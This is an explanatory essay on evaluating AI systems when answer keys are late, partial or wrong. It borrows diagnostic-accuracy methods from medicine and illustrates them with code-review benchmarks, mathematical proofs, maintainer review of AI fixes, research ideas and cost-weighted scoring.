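# Evaluating capable AI systems when correct answers are late, incomplete or unreliable

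## How medicine tests a diagnostic test, and how AI evaluation resembles it

To measure how well an AI system does a task, evaluators usually run it on a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with known answers, and report the share of its outputs that match those answers. This works as long as someone has the answers. But for much of the work that people now want from AI, such as reviewing software, reading scans or answering open research questions, the answers may arrive months after the outputs, exist for only some of them, contain errors, or omit something the user cares about, such as what a solution would cost.

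Medicine faced this difficulty long before AI did, when evaluating diagnostic tests. A laboratory with a new blood test for an infection can't be sure who is infected, because the other tests it has for comparison are also flawed. Medical statisticians have developed study designs, corrections and reporting rules to deal with this. In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that AI evaluation should learn from other fields, including pharmaceuticals, aerospace and transport. Evaluators in those fields tie their measurements to performance in real use, a purpose for which Weidinger, Raji and colleagues consider AI's static benchmarks badly suited. They also note that developers design generative AI to be open-ended, which makes it hard to say what an evaluation should measure. The methods used for diagnostic tests are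 therefore most useful for AI tasks that require a verdict on each case.

### The accuracy study and its table

In a diagnostic accuracy study, researchers recruit patients whom doctors suspect of having a disease. They give every patient the new test, and also use the best available method to establish whether the patient has the disease. They then count how often the two results agree. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a checklist for reporting such studies, calls the new test the index test, the disease the target condition, and the best available method the reference standard.

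The same scheme fits an AI system that reviews code changes before programmers merge them into a shared program. The AI either flags a change as faulty or lets it pass. Suppose it reviews 1,000 changes, of which 200 are faulty. It flags 240, and 160 of those are faulty. The AI reviewer is the index test, "this change is faulty" is the target condition, and for now we assume the reference standard is always correct.

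| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 80 | 240 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 720 | 760 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of faulty changes that the reviewer flags, 160 out of 200, or 0.80. Specificity is the share of sound changes that it passes, 720 out of 800, or 0.90. Both are calculated from the columns and describe the reviewer. A programmer looking at a flag wants to know how likely it is to be right. That likelihood is the positive predictive value, 160 out of 240, or 0.67. The negative predictive value is the share of passed changes that are sound, 720 out of 760, or 0.95. Both predictive values are calculated from the rows. Prevalence is the share of all changes that are faulty, here 0.20.

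Accuracy, the figure most benchmarks report, would be 0.88, since the reviewer is right about 880 changes. A reviewer that never flags anything would score 0.80, so 0.88 is less impressive than it sounds.

Predictive values depend on prevalence, and the dependence is steep:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

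If only 50 of 1,000 changes were faulty, the reviewer, with the same sensitivity and specificity, would flag 40 of them along with 95 sound ones, and its positive predictive value would fall from 0.67 to 0.30. A positive predictive value measured on a benchmark can therefore mislead when the share of faulty cases is different in use. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, had six language models review short programs from benchmarks that pair each correct program with a buggy twin. With corrected labels, and a prompt asking for an explanation and a fix, the models wrongly rejected 5.9% of correct programs and wrongly accepted 0.8% of buggy ones. When half the programs are buggy, those rates give a positive predictive value of 0.94. Farrag also works out the case of 100 submissions with 10 buggy programs, where the same rates imply about 0.65. That is slightly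 below the invented reviewer's original 0.67, even though Farrag's models have better sensitivity and specificity.

Sensitivity and specificity are less stable than the formula suggests. Bossuyt and colleagues stress that they vary with the patients and with whatever tests those patients have already had. AI code review has the same problem. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, built CRBugBench, a set of past code changes that each introduced a bug people later confirmed. The best AI reviewer named the bug among its top five comments in 71.9% of the open-source cases, but performance dropped by up to 25.5% on one company's private code, where reviewers more often needed to know the wider project. Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench-v2*, found that even the strongest systems they tried caught only about a third of known defects.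 The two benchmarks use different models, bugs and scoring, and neither figure is a general sensitivity for AI code review. Neither benchmark can measure specificity, because every case in both contains a bug.

How accurate a test needs to be depends on how it will be used. *STARD 2015 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies* (Cohen, Korevaar and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes triage tests, which decide who gets further testing, from add-on tests, which follow existing tests, and replacement tests, which take the place of existing ones. If the AI reviewer does triage and people read only what it flags, the 40 faults it misses go into the product. If people read everything anyway, the misses do little harm and the 80 false alarms are the main problem.

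### Two ways to map the scheme onto AI

In the code-review example, the AI system is the index test and the answer key is the reference standard. The same comparison applies to any system that judges cases that exist independently of it.

Many AI systems write an essay, a proof or a program instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict, so a separate grader has to decide whether the output is good. The grader is often another language model, because expert time is expensive. Since the grader gives the verdict, it is the index test, and expert judgement is the reference standard.

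| | Studying the AI system | Studying the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Index test | the AI system | the person or model that marks outputs |
| Reference standard | the answer key | expert judgement |
| Target condition | for example, "this change is faulty" | for example, "this output is correct" |
| Prevalence | share of changes that are faulty | share of outputs that are correct |

The last row has a useful consequence. When the target condition is "this output is correct", the prevalence is the AI system's true accuracy, the very number the evaluator is after. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) writes the relation as

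p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

where θ is the true accuracy, p the share of outputs the grader marks correct, q₁ its sensitivity and q₀ its specificity. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) illustrates the bias with a grader whose sensitivity is 0.9 and specificity 0.7. Put those into the formula and a system that is right half the time scores 60%, while one that is right 90% of the time scores 84%. The grader flatters the weak system, shortchanges the strong one and shrinks a real gap of 40 points to 24.

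Real graders vary widely. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) gives a full two-by-two table for GPT-5.4 judging whether paired items from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 calibration pairs, it correctly identified 61 of the 70 similar pairs (sensitivity 0.87) and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones (specificity 0.97). In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a model monitoring AI agents that handle transactions in a live service had a sensitivity of about 0.2 to patterns of defects. That study counts a fault as the positive result, whereas the formula above counts a correct answer as positive. Changing which result is positive swaps sensitivity and specificity, so readers need to know which one the evaluator chose before they can interpret a reported "sensitivity".

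Both mappings often apply to a single number. CRBugBench measures how many bugs an AI reviewer finds, but a panel of three language models decides whether a comment describes the known bug. Yang and colleagues therefore tested the panel too, by marking 40 samples themselves. Their marks agreed closely with the panel's, with a kappa of 0.89 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect).

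### Why "reference standard" and not "ground truth"

AI researchers usually call the answers in a benchmark the ground truth. Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti (2024), in *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, ask authors to drop the term, which comes from meteorology and means an observation made on the ground instead of by remote sensing. They object that it suggests someone knows the absolute truth, when a medical label is typically an expert's opinion and may be uncertain. They also reject "gold standard", a term from monetary economics, because it suggests a fixed measure where there may be none. For Bossuyt and colleagues, a gold standard would be a reference standard free of error, so anyone who uses the term has to defend the claim that their standard has no errors. That claim is hard to defend for endometriosis. Doctors have traditionally confirmed the disease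 by surgery, with or without tissue analysis, but *The problem with the ‘truth’* describes known limits to both methods and no clear agreement on what the gold standard now is. A model trained on labels from these methods will reproduce their limits.

The choice of word matters because a result that holds under one sensible reference may not hold under another. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026), 51 high-school students looked for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without help from a deliberately imperfect AI. Measured against the labels of the public image repository, their accuracy rose with the AI's help from 60.4% to 65.3%, a statistically significant gain. The researchers then asked a radiologist and two radiology residents to grade the same images. This panel put 23 of the 50 in a doubtful grade between healthy and diseased.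 Measured against the panel's grades for the other 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which was not significant. Dropping 23 images weakens any statistical test, but the gain was also not significant when the researchers kept those images and counted them all as diseased, or all as healthy.

One likely explanation is that the AI had learned from the repository's own labels. Where those labels systematically miss disease, the AI tends to miss it too, and a student who repeats the error is marked correct. The panel's verdicts may also be wrong. Before discussion, its members agreed only modestly even on whether disease was present (kappa 0.38). The paper calls the panel's verdicts the "Platinum Standard" but also describes them as "a competing expert reference, not a demonstrated improvement".

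### Four ways a reference standard falls short

*Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) describes the classical accuracy study, in which everyone takes both the test being evaluated and a reference test, the two are close together in time, and the reference makes no errors. AI evaluation routinely breaks all three conditions, and its reference answers can also be incomplete.

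Some correct answers arrive late. Human reviewers caught half of CRBugBench's open-source bugs before the change was merged, and the other half were reported and fixed afterwards. The best AI reviewer found 79.6% of the early bugs and 64.2% of the late ones. An evaluator who stopped at the merge would have published the higher figure and counted a correct warning about a late bug as a false alarm. Waiting can also make the answer less reliable. *PRIDASE 2024 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies in endodontics* warns that over a long gap a disease may worsen, improve or be treated, so the reference result no longer describes the patient's condition at the time of the index test. In software, tracing a bug back to the change that caused it is difficult. Yang and colleagues' tracing method produced 8,846 pairs of a fix and the earlier change it seemed to repair. They kept the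 12 highest-ranked pairs from each repository, 1,168 in all, and a further check by a language model reduced these to 736.

Answers exist for only some outputs. A busy team checks only the 240 flagged changes, not the 760 others. It learns that the positive predictive value is 0.67, but nothing about the 40 faults it missed. If it computes sensitivity from the faults it knows about, it gets 160 out of 160 instead of the correct 160 out of 200. Doctors do much the same. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2025) explains that the definitive test may be invasive, slow or costly, and that patients with a positive first result are more likely to get it. Statisticians have devised dozens of ways to correct for this bias.

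The reference answers used to score an AI system can be wrong. Farrag's study repeated an earlier one by Jin and Chen, who had found that language models reject much correct code when asked to explain and fix it. One of the benchmarks was Mostly Basic Programming Problems, a collection of short exercises with tests. The released checking code defined those tests but never ran them, so it could not confirm that a program was correct. Farrag audited the labels with stronger tests, but counterexamples then exposed defects in another 79 programs that had passed the audit. If a defective program is labelled correct, a reviewer that rightly rejects it is marked wrong.

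An answer key of known bugs can show whether a reviewer found them, but not how many useless comments the programmer had to read. *CR-Bench* (2026) says engineers who work with live review tools report that noisy comments slow them down and discourage them from using the tools. Its successor, CR-Bench-v2, therefore scores the share of useful comments separately from the share of defects found. The key also leaves out cost. Yang and colleagues found that a prompt encouraging more exploration improved bug detection by up to 5.8% for about 10% more cost, while a team of several agents improved it by 4.7% at more than five times the cost. The two approaches look similar if they are scored only on bugs found. Medicine distinguishes a test's accuracy from its clinical utility, which is whether using the test improves patients' health.

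### Why the trouble grows with capability

Easy tasks have answer keys because somebody has already done them. For harder tasks, evaluators have to rely on experts, who are slow and disagree, or on later outcomes, and for the hardest tasks there may be neither. *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 500 Stack Exchange questions that had gone unanswered for at least two years. Because there was no answer key, it used language models to screen out bad answers and left the rest for human experts to check. The best model's answers passed the screen on 15% of the questions, and the experts confirmed some of those as correct.

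Encouragingly, Nie and colleagues found that as models became stronger, their ability to check answers to hard questions improved faster than their ability to produce them. In some fields checking can be nearly mechanical, as when software verifies mathematical proofs. But to measure how well models check answers, the researchers needed questions with known answers, so they used an existing exam and 30 Stack Exchange questions that people had already resolved. It is harder to establish whether the advantage carries over to questions nobody has answered, because they have no reference answers.

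Errors in an answer key also matter more as the systems being tested improve. In Jin and Chen's original results, models rejected on average 60.7% of the programs labelled correct. The newer models Farrag tested rejected 20.3% under the same scoring, and 5.9% with the corrected labels. The last two figures cover somewhat different sets of programs, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a large part of the newer models' apparent errors came from the old scoring. A few wrong labels have little effect on the measured error rate of a system that is wrong more than half the time, but they can account for most of the apparent errors once a system is wrong only one time in twenty.

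## Deciding what a correct answer must include, from correctness to cost and feasibility

An answer key records whether each output meets some condition. People have to write that condition down before they can build a key or look for mistakes in one. Two careful experts can reach opposite verdicts on the same output, without either making a mistake, because they disagree about what the output was supposed to do. Appendicitis shows how much the wording of the condition matters.

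### One disease, two definitions

After a surgeon removes a suspect appendix, a pathologist can examine the tissue under a microscope (histology). Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2007), in *Evaluation of diagnostic tests when there is no gold standard*, note that most accuracy studies of scans for appendicitis use histology as the reference standard. Inflammation comes in degrees, so someone has to decide how much counts as appendicitis. Doctors can instead leave the appendix in place and watch whether the patient gets better (clinical follow-up). Some people with an inflamed appendix recover without treatment, and they would be counted as having appendicitis by histology but not by follow-up.

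Suppose 100 people come to hospital with abdominal pain. Forty have an inflamed appendix, and ten of those forty would recover without treatment. A scan that flags all forty is perfect by histology. By follow-up, it raises ten false alarms among the 70 people who don't need treatment, so its specificity is 60 out of 70, or 0.86. Another scan flags only the 30 people who need treatment. It is perfect by follow-up, but its sensitivity by histology is 30 out of 40, or 0.75. More data won't settle which scan is more accurate, because that depends on whether the scan is meant to detect inflammation or the need for treatment.

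Histology looks like the stricter standard, but it may not be the more relevant one. De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues point out in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* that a doctor deciding whether to operate may care less about inflamed cells than about whether the patient will recover without an operation. Follow-up without surgery would show who recovers, but nobody could ethically withhold surgery from every patient. The most relevant definition may therefore be one that researchers can't apply to everybody.

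The treatments available also affect which definition is useful. *Diagnosis of Uncomplicated and Complicated Appendicitis in Adults* (Bom, Scheijmans and colleagues, 2021) describes growing evidence that uncomplicated and complicated appendicitis are different diseases. In uncomplicated appendicitis, the appendix is inflamed but has no dead tissue or perforation. Antibiotics may be enough, and some cases clear up without them. Complicated appendicitis usually needs an emergency operation, and delay leads to more complications. A doctor who is considering antibiotics therefore needs a test that misses very few cases of complicated appendicitis. False alarms matter less because those patients get surgery, which was still the standard treatment when the paper was written. A study that only measures how well a scan detects appendicitis doesn't show whether the scan can tell the two kinds apart.

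In practice, researchers often mix definitions of a correct answer. *Clinical Scores and Machine Learning at Matched Variable Domains in Acute Appendicitis* covers 761 patients. Surgeons operated on 180 of them, and histology confirmed appendicitis in 178. The negative group consisted of the other two and the 581 patients who had no operation. For those 581, the researchers relied on the treating doctor's final diagnosis, supported by a CT scan and the course of the illness. If the scan missed a mild appendicitis that cleared up untreated, the patient would count as negative. If a surgeon had operated on the same patient, histology could have confirmed appendicitis.

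Rutjes and colleagues advise researchers to define the target condition first and then choose a reference standard that suits it. AI evaluators often start instead with something they can score automatically, such as a list of known bugs, and the target condition becomes whatever that list covers.

For the code reviewer in the previous section, "this change is faulty" is too vague to be a usable definition. One team might mean that the change will cause behaviour that users report as a bug within six months. Another might mean that a maintainer would refuse to merge it as submitted. The teams will disagree about ugly code that works and about tidy code that fails in rare situations.

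Specialists find this difficult too. In *Developing a framework for assessing the applicability of the target condition*, Tomlinson, Holmes and colleagues examined 50 reviews of diagnostic tests from Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. In each, the reviewers had expressed serious concern that some study's reference standard didn't fit the review's question. Tomlinson and colleagues attributed 21 of these cases to insufficient information and seven to reviewers misunderstanding what they were meant to judge. They suggest checking for four problems, which can also affect an answer key for code review. The key may cover only some kinds of fault, such as crashes but not security holes. It may use a different threshold, such as including only bugs serious enough for someone to report. The evaluators may have been unable to apply the key to every change, or the key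 may misclassify some changes.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Even in mathematics, where correctness seems to need the least explanation, an answer can be technically correct without answering the intended question. Google DeepMind tested its Gemini model on 700 questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all listed as open in a public database. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, used AI to check the model's attempts in ordinary mathematical prose, which left 212 candidate solutions for human experts. The experts could grade 200 of these, and found 137 wrong and 63 technically correct. Only 13 of the 63 answered the question as Erdős had intended it.

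The other 50 validly answered a different reading of the question. Mathematicians often state a problem loosely and trust colleagues to fill in the obvious conditions. Taken literally, the statement may have a trivial answer, perhaps because its author forgot to exclude a degenerate case. A proof that relies on that omission is valid but of no interest to anyone working on the problem.

Not all of the 13 added to mathematical knowledge. Feng and colleagues describe five as seemingly new solutions that the AI found on its own. For the other eight, a solution already existed in the literature.

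| Target condition | Solutions that meet it | Share of the 200 graded |
|---|---|---|
| Technically correct | 63 | 31.5% |
| Correct, and answers the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |
| Correct, as intended, and seemingly new | 5 | 2.5% |

All three percentages describe the same model on the same problems, and which one to report as its success rate depends on the purpose. Someone studying whether the model can construct valid arguments might well want the 31.5%. A mathematician deciding whether to read the output would want to know that experts had to grade about 15 candidates for each one that answered the intended question, and 40 for each one that seemed new.

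Novelty is also much harder to establish than validity. A week after first posting the paper, Feng and colleagues reclassified one solution as an independent rediscovery, leaving five new ones. They conclude that the problems they addressed had stayed "open" because they were obscure rather than hard. Software that verifies proofs wouldn't have caught the rediscovery, because novelty depends on what other people have already published. It also wouldn't have reliably caught the 50 misreadings, because it checks a proof against a formal statement that someone has to write first, and that statement can contain the same misreading.

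### Passing the tests and being fit to merge

Automated tests are the usual check in software. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. An AI agent writes a fix for each problem, and the fix counts as correct if it passes the tests. Tests can be faulty, and even good ones cover only part of what a project needs from a change.

In March 2026 researchers measured how much the tests leave out. They recruited four active maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, from three of the 12 projects. The maintainers reviewed 296 fixes written by five AI models, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. Most of the fixes had passed the tests, but the researchers included 31 that hadn't, to see whether the tests were rejecting good fixes. They found good fixes that had been rejected on only one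 of the 27 problems involved.

Maintainers aren't perfectly consistent, so the researchers also gave them 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. The researchers divided each AI model's acceptance rate by this baseline, so a rate of 34% would become a score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the tests. Roughly half of the AI fixes that passed the tests would not have gone into the projects.

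Without the adjustment the gap is 35 points. Dividing by 0.68 assumes that maintainers refused good AI code for the same reasons, and at the same rate, as good human code. Some evidence suggests the refusals were a matter of taste, because the maintainers rated about 85% of the human fixes as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable. But the conditions were also artificial, since the maintainers couldn't run their projects' usual automatic checks, the problems were old, and the maintainers may have recognised some of the human fixes. Someone who wants to know how often a maintainer would accept AI code needs the unadjusted rate, but the adjusted rate is more useful for comparing AI code with human work that projects have accepted.

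The maintainers also recorded a main reason for each refusal. Some fixes passed the tests but contained bugs or didn't solve the reported problem. Others broke code elsewhere in the project, and others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The mix of reasons differed between models, which a single pass rate would hide. The acceptance rate hardly rose between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, but many more of the refused fixes passed the tests and fell short only on code quality. That difference would matter to someone who wants a script to use once and doesn't care about conventions.

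The researchers caution that each agent had one attempt, whereas a human programmer would read the reviewer's comments and revise. They don't claim to have found a limit on what the agents can do, and they think better prompting could fix many of the problems. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, so the acceptance rates can't be used to judge current systems. Acceptance by a maintainer on first submission is a stricter target condition than acceptance after one round of comments. To find out how much work an agent saves, an evaluator should probably allow the round of comments and count the time it takes.

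### Research ideas before and after someone carries them out

A research idea is harder to judge than code, because its value depends on what happens when someone tries it. In an earlier study, expert reviewers rated a language model's ideas as more novel than those of human researchers. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had people carry out the ideas.

They recruited 43 researchers, asked which topics each preferred, and assigned each an idea at random from those topics. Of the 43 ideas, 24 came from an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 19 from human experts. The participants had three months, spent 103 hours on average, and wrote a short paper on the results. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Then 58 expert reviewers scored the papers and the code without knowing where the ideas came from. The table compares these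 scores with those the same ideas received as proposals.

| Mean score, out of 10 | Human ideas, as proposed | Human ideas, carried out | AI ideas, as proposed | AI ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell by between one and two points on every measure. The human ideas' scores barely changed, except for the overall score, which fell by about 0.6. The difference between the two drops is statistically significant on all four measures.

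The AI ideas also started ahead and finished behind, but the evidence for that reversal is weaker. If each of the 181 reviews counts as an independent observation, the human ideas' final lead is significant on every measure except novelty. If each idea counts as one observation, the lead isn't significant on any measure. Counting by idea is safer because four or five reviewers scored each project, and their scores for the same project are likely to be similar. The study shows that the AI ideas lost their lead but leaves open whether the human ideas were better.

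The reviewers' comments help explain the drop. When they had only a proposal, reviewers often assumed the method would work. Once they had results, they marked down methods that barely improved on simple alternatives. They also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs, which hardly anyone had raised at the proposal stage.

Feasibility explains less of the result. Six AI ideas called for human raters, but the participants used automatic grading instead to save time and money. In one case, a reviewer of the proposal had said the planned study with native speakers could be a major contribution, and a reviewer of the finished paper complained that nobody had checked the outputs by hand. But the result still holds when Si and colleagues exclude all six ideas.

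One participant found the assigned idea too vague to carry out without inventing parts of the method, so Si and colleagues ended that project and excluded it. Excluding it makes sense if the aim is to compare finished projects. But if the target condition includes feasibility, the idea should count as a failure.

The study is small, covers only new ways of prompting language models, and used a model from 2024, but the general difficulty doesn't depend on the model. Scores before and after execution were only weakly correlated in most cases, and the correlation was moderately negative for excitement about the AI ideas. An evaluator who judged only the proposals would have learned little about which ideas were worth a hundred hours' work.

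### Whether the patient gets better

In medicine, what ultimately matters is the patient's health, but few evaluations of medical AI measure it. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, started from a systematic review of 4,609 clinical evaluations of language models, 789 of which nominally involved treatment. Of those 789, 702 relied on guidelines or human opinion to decide what was correct. Only 180 were reusable benchmarks about treatment, and just 16 of those used what happened to real patients. Kaul and Khurshid classified the studies themselves and are arguing for a change in the field, but the share that used patient outcomes would remain tiny even if others disagreed with them about dozens of studies.

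Guidelines and drug labels are reasonable sources, but each serves a particular purpose. A label limits how a manufacturer may market a drug. It doesn't discuss off-label (unapproved) uses, which account for 30–80% of prescriptions in some fields. Kaul and Khurshid wrote a question based on a published case in which the drug ivacaftor had cured a patient's recurring pancreatitis, and ran it through the automated checks that one benchmark's developers had used to validate answers against drug labels. The checks accepted "ineffective" as the correct answer. When Kaul and Khurshid also supplied the case report, the language model used in the checks chose the right answer. This is a single question, designed to get past the checks, and the benchmark's developers also had pharmacists verify their questions. But it shows that checking answers against labels can test whether the label supports a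 treatment instead of whether the treatment works.

Another example concerns an 87-year-old woman with heart disease and swollen legs. Her doctor realised that one of her drugs was causing the swelling, stopped it, and cut the dose of a second drug she was taking to treat the swelling. OpenEvidence, an AI service for clinicians, recommended increasing the dose of the second drug and described its answer as guideline-directed. Guidelines don't usually deal with side effects that doctors have mistaken for a new illness, so an evaluator scoring agreement with the guidelines could have marked the AI's answer correct.

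Asking clinicians directly doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Clinicians wrote the marking criteria for the benchmark HealthBench Professional, but Kaul and Khurshid found that about 86% of the criteria on clinical facts or decisions came straight from a guideline or similar document. Large studies of actual practice put doctors' agreement with guidelines at about 55–60%. Some of that gap is surely bad practice, but some may be good judgement about individual patients, which clinicians leave out when asked to write down rules.

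Real outcomes have drawbacks as a reference standard too. A doctor sees what happened after the treatment a patient received, but not what would have happened after a different one. Randomised trials address this by comparing groups, but they give average effects, often in patients unlike those in ordinary clinics. Kaul and Khurshid suggest testing whether an AI can predict the results of completed trials. This avoids waiting for new outcomes, but the model may have read about some of those trials. Kaul and Khurshid also accept that people's opinions are the right standard for qualities such as empathy.

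Doctors have learned not to assume that a more sensitive test helps patients. In randomised trials, screening for breast, prostate and lung cancer turned out to be less worthwhile than they had expected. Screening can find tumours that would never have caused harm, and treating them exposes people to risk for no benefit. Similarly, the AI that finds the most polyps during a colonoscopy may not prevent the most deaths.

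### What it costs to get the answer

Even an answer that is right and useful may cost too much. Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the need for economic modelling*, looked at economic evaluations of diagnostic tests and found that accuracy studies often omit what economists need. They propose eight additions to the STARD 2015 checklist. One is the cost of performing the test, including equipment, staff and licences as well as the list price. Another is what happens to people who get a false result, and how long the mistake goes undiscovered. In one evaluation of a device for diagnosing asthma, economists had to ask experts to estimate how many years a wrong diagnosis would last. For tests that use AI, Xie and colleagues also want researchers to report whether accuracy changes over time.

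An evaluator of AI systems could ask for the same information. The price of running a model corresponds to the list price of a medical test. The full cost also includes paying people to prepare the inputs, check the outputs and repair the damage from wrong answers that the checks miss.

Costs also depend on the order of the tests. Xie and colleagues describe a model of screening for latent tuberculosis with a skin test and a blood test. If doctors give the blood test only to people with a positive skin test, and treat only those who are positive on both, fewer people get treatment and the cost per person falls, compared with using either test alone. If they give the skin test to people with a negative blood test, and treat anyone who is positive on either, treatment and costs both rise. Microsoft's 2025 sequential diagnosis benchmark brings this kind of trade-off into AI evaluation by charging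 for each test the system orders.

The AI code reviewer from the previous section flagged 240 of 1,000 changes and caught 160 of the 200 faults, a sensitivity of 0.80. Suppose each AI review costs $1, and a human expert who never makes mistakes charges $20 a change. If the expert reads only the flagged changes, the team spends $5,800 ($1,000 on the AI and $4,800 on the expert) and finds 160 faults. If the expert reads every change without the AI, the team spends $20,000 and finds all 200. The last 40 faults cost an extra $14,200, or $355 each, so having the expert read everything is worth it if a missed fault does more than $355 of damage. To choose between the two options, the team needs an estimate of that damage as well as the reviewer's sensitivity.

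The choice of cost measure can also change which system looks best. In *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation*, Zhang (2026) compared ways of using a language model to improve a pool of rough research ideas. Refining every idea gave the highest average quality. Refining a few chosen at random had the lowest total cost of the methods that worked, and refining a few chosen for variety had the lowest cost per good idea, though all these differences were modest. A small language model both wrote and rated the ideas, and nobody carried them out, so given Si and colleagues' results, the quality ratings deserve little trust.

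### Scoring several dimensions at once

Once the target condition includes more than correctness, the evaluator has to decide how to present the parts. The simplest way is to give each its own column. Suppose system A is right 80% of the time and costs $50 a task, while system B is right 70% of the time and costs $2. If one system were both more accurate and cheaper, the choice would be clear from the columns. Here the reader has to weigh ten percentage points of accuracy against $48 a task.

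An evaluator can also set thresholds. Only A meets a requirement of at least 75% accuracy, and only B meets a limit of $10 a task. Thresholds make sense when no saving could make up for a failure, as with dangerous advice. But they fail a system at 74.9% and pass one at 75.1%, even though that difference is far smaller than the error in most measurements. They also ignore how much better than the threshold a system is.

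Expected value puts everything in one unit, usually money. If a system is right with probability *a*, each right answer gains *G*, each wrong answer loses *L*, and each task costs *c* to run, its expected value per task is

value = *a* × *G* − (1 − *a*) × *L* − *c*

Suppose system A answers 80% of tasks correctly and costs $50 a task, while system B answers 70% correctly and costs $2 a task. If a right answer gains $100 and a wrong one loses $40, A is worth 0.8 × $100 − 0.2 × $40 − $50 = $22 a task, and B is worth 0.7 × $100 − 0.3 × $40 − $2 = $56. If a right answer gains $1,000 and nothing else changes, A is worth $742 a task and B $686.

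| | A: 80% right, $50 a task | B: 70% right, $2 a task |
|---|---|---|
| Value per task if a right answer gains $100 | $22 | $56 |
| Value per task if a right answer gains $1,000 | $742 | $686 |
| Running cost per right answer | $62.50 | $2.86 |

Cost per right answer, shown in the last row, is a poor substitute for expected value because it leaves out what a right answer is worth. B does far better on this measure whether that value is $100 or $1,000.

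Replacing B with A turns a wrong answer into a right one on one task in ten. This is worth 0.10 × (*G* + *L*) per task and costs an extra $48, so A is the better choice when *G* + *L* is more than $480. With a loss of $40 for a wrong answer, a right answer must be worth more than $440.

The accuracies are only estimates, and their errors matter more when a right answer gains more. If the evaluator measured each system on its own random sample of 200 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the ten-point difference in accuracy runs from about 2 to 18 points. When a right answer gains $100, B's lead of $34 has an interval of roughly $22 to $46, so B is clearly better. When a right answer gains $1,000, A's lead of $56 has an interval from about −$32 to $144, so the evaluator can't tell which system is better. Testing both systems on the same tasks would usually narrow these intervals.

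The formula also treats all tasks as equally valuable. In a set of 100 tasks, ten might be worth $1,000 each and the other 90 worth $100 each. If each system is as accurate on the valuable tasks as on the ordinary ones, A is worth $94 a task and B $119. But if B still gets 70 tasks right and only four of them are valuable ones, its value drops to $92 a task, just below A's. When the stakes vary this much, the evaluator should add up the value task by task instead of multiplying average accuracy by average value. Different kinds of error may also need separate losses, because a false alarm from the code reviewer wastes a few minutes, while a missed fault may take down a service.

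The best argument for a single number is that people have to choose. Someone who buys A or B has put a value on accuracy, even if they never wrote it down. To use the formula, they have to state that value, and colleagues can then object to a particular figure. When readers see only separate columns, they tend to give most weight to the one they are used to, which in AI is accuracy.

The argument against this is that the gains and losses fall on the user, and the publisher of a benchmark doesn't know them. A hospital and a student may ask the same medical question with very different amounts at stake. Some losses, such as a patient's death, are hard to express in money, and people who accept the calculation for software may reasonably reject it in such cases. If a system's value falls from one version to the next, the single number also doesn't show whether the system became less accurate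 or more expensive. And once developers compete on that number, the people who chose the values used to calculate it also determine what developers work on.

The argument for a single number seems to outweigh these objections for a decision inside one organisation, but not for a published benchmark. A publisher can give readers most of what they need by reporting accuracy, the types of error and the full cost in separate columns, applying thresholds only to harms that no saving could excuse, and adding the break-even point. Readers comparing A and B would then know that A is worth its price only if the gain from a right answer plus the loss from a wrong one exceeds $480, and they could use their own figures to check whether it does.

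## Auditing the answer key

Evaluators who have decided what a correct answer must include still need to know how many entries in their key are wrong. Those errors can raise an AI system's score if the system tends to make the same ones, or lower it if it doesn't. Evaluators can't tell which has happened from the score alone.

### What a faulty key does to a score

The code reviewer from the earlier sections had a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90 on 1,000 changes, 200 of them faulty. Those figures assumed a perfect answer key. A more realistic key might have a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. It would correctly label 180 of the faulty changes, miss the other 20, and wrongly label 40 of the 800 sound changes as faulty. An evaluator who trusted it would count 220 faulty changes and 780 sound ones.

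We assume for now that the AI's errors are independent of the key's, so the AI is no more likely to miss a fault that the key has missed than any other fault. Among the 220 changes labelled faulty, the AI flags 80% of the 180 real faults (144) and 10% of the 40 sound changes (4), so its apparent sensitivity is 148 out of 220, or 0.67. Among the 780 labelled sound, it passes 90% of the 760 sound changes (684) and 20% of the 20 faults (4), so its apparent specificity is 688 out of 780, or 0.88.

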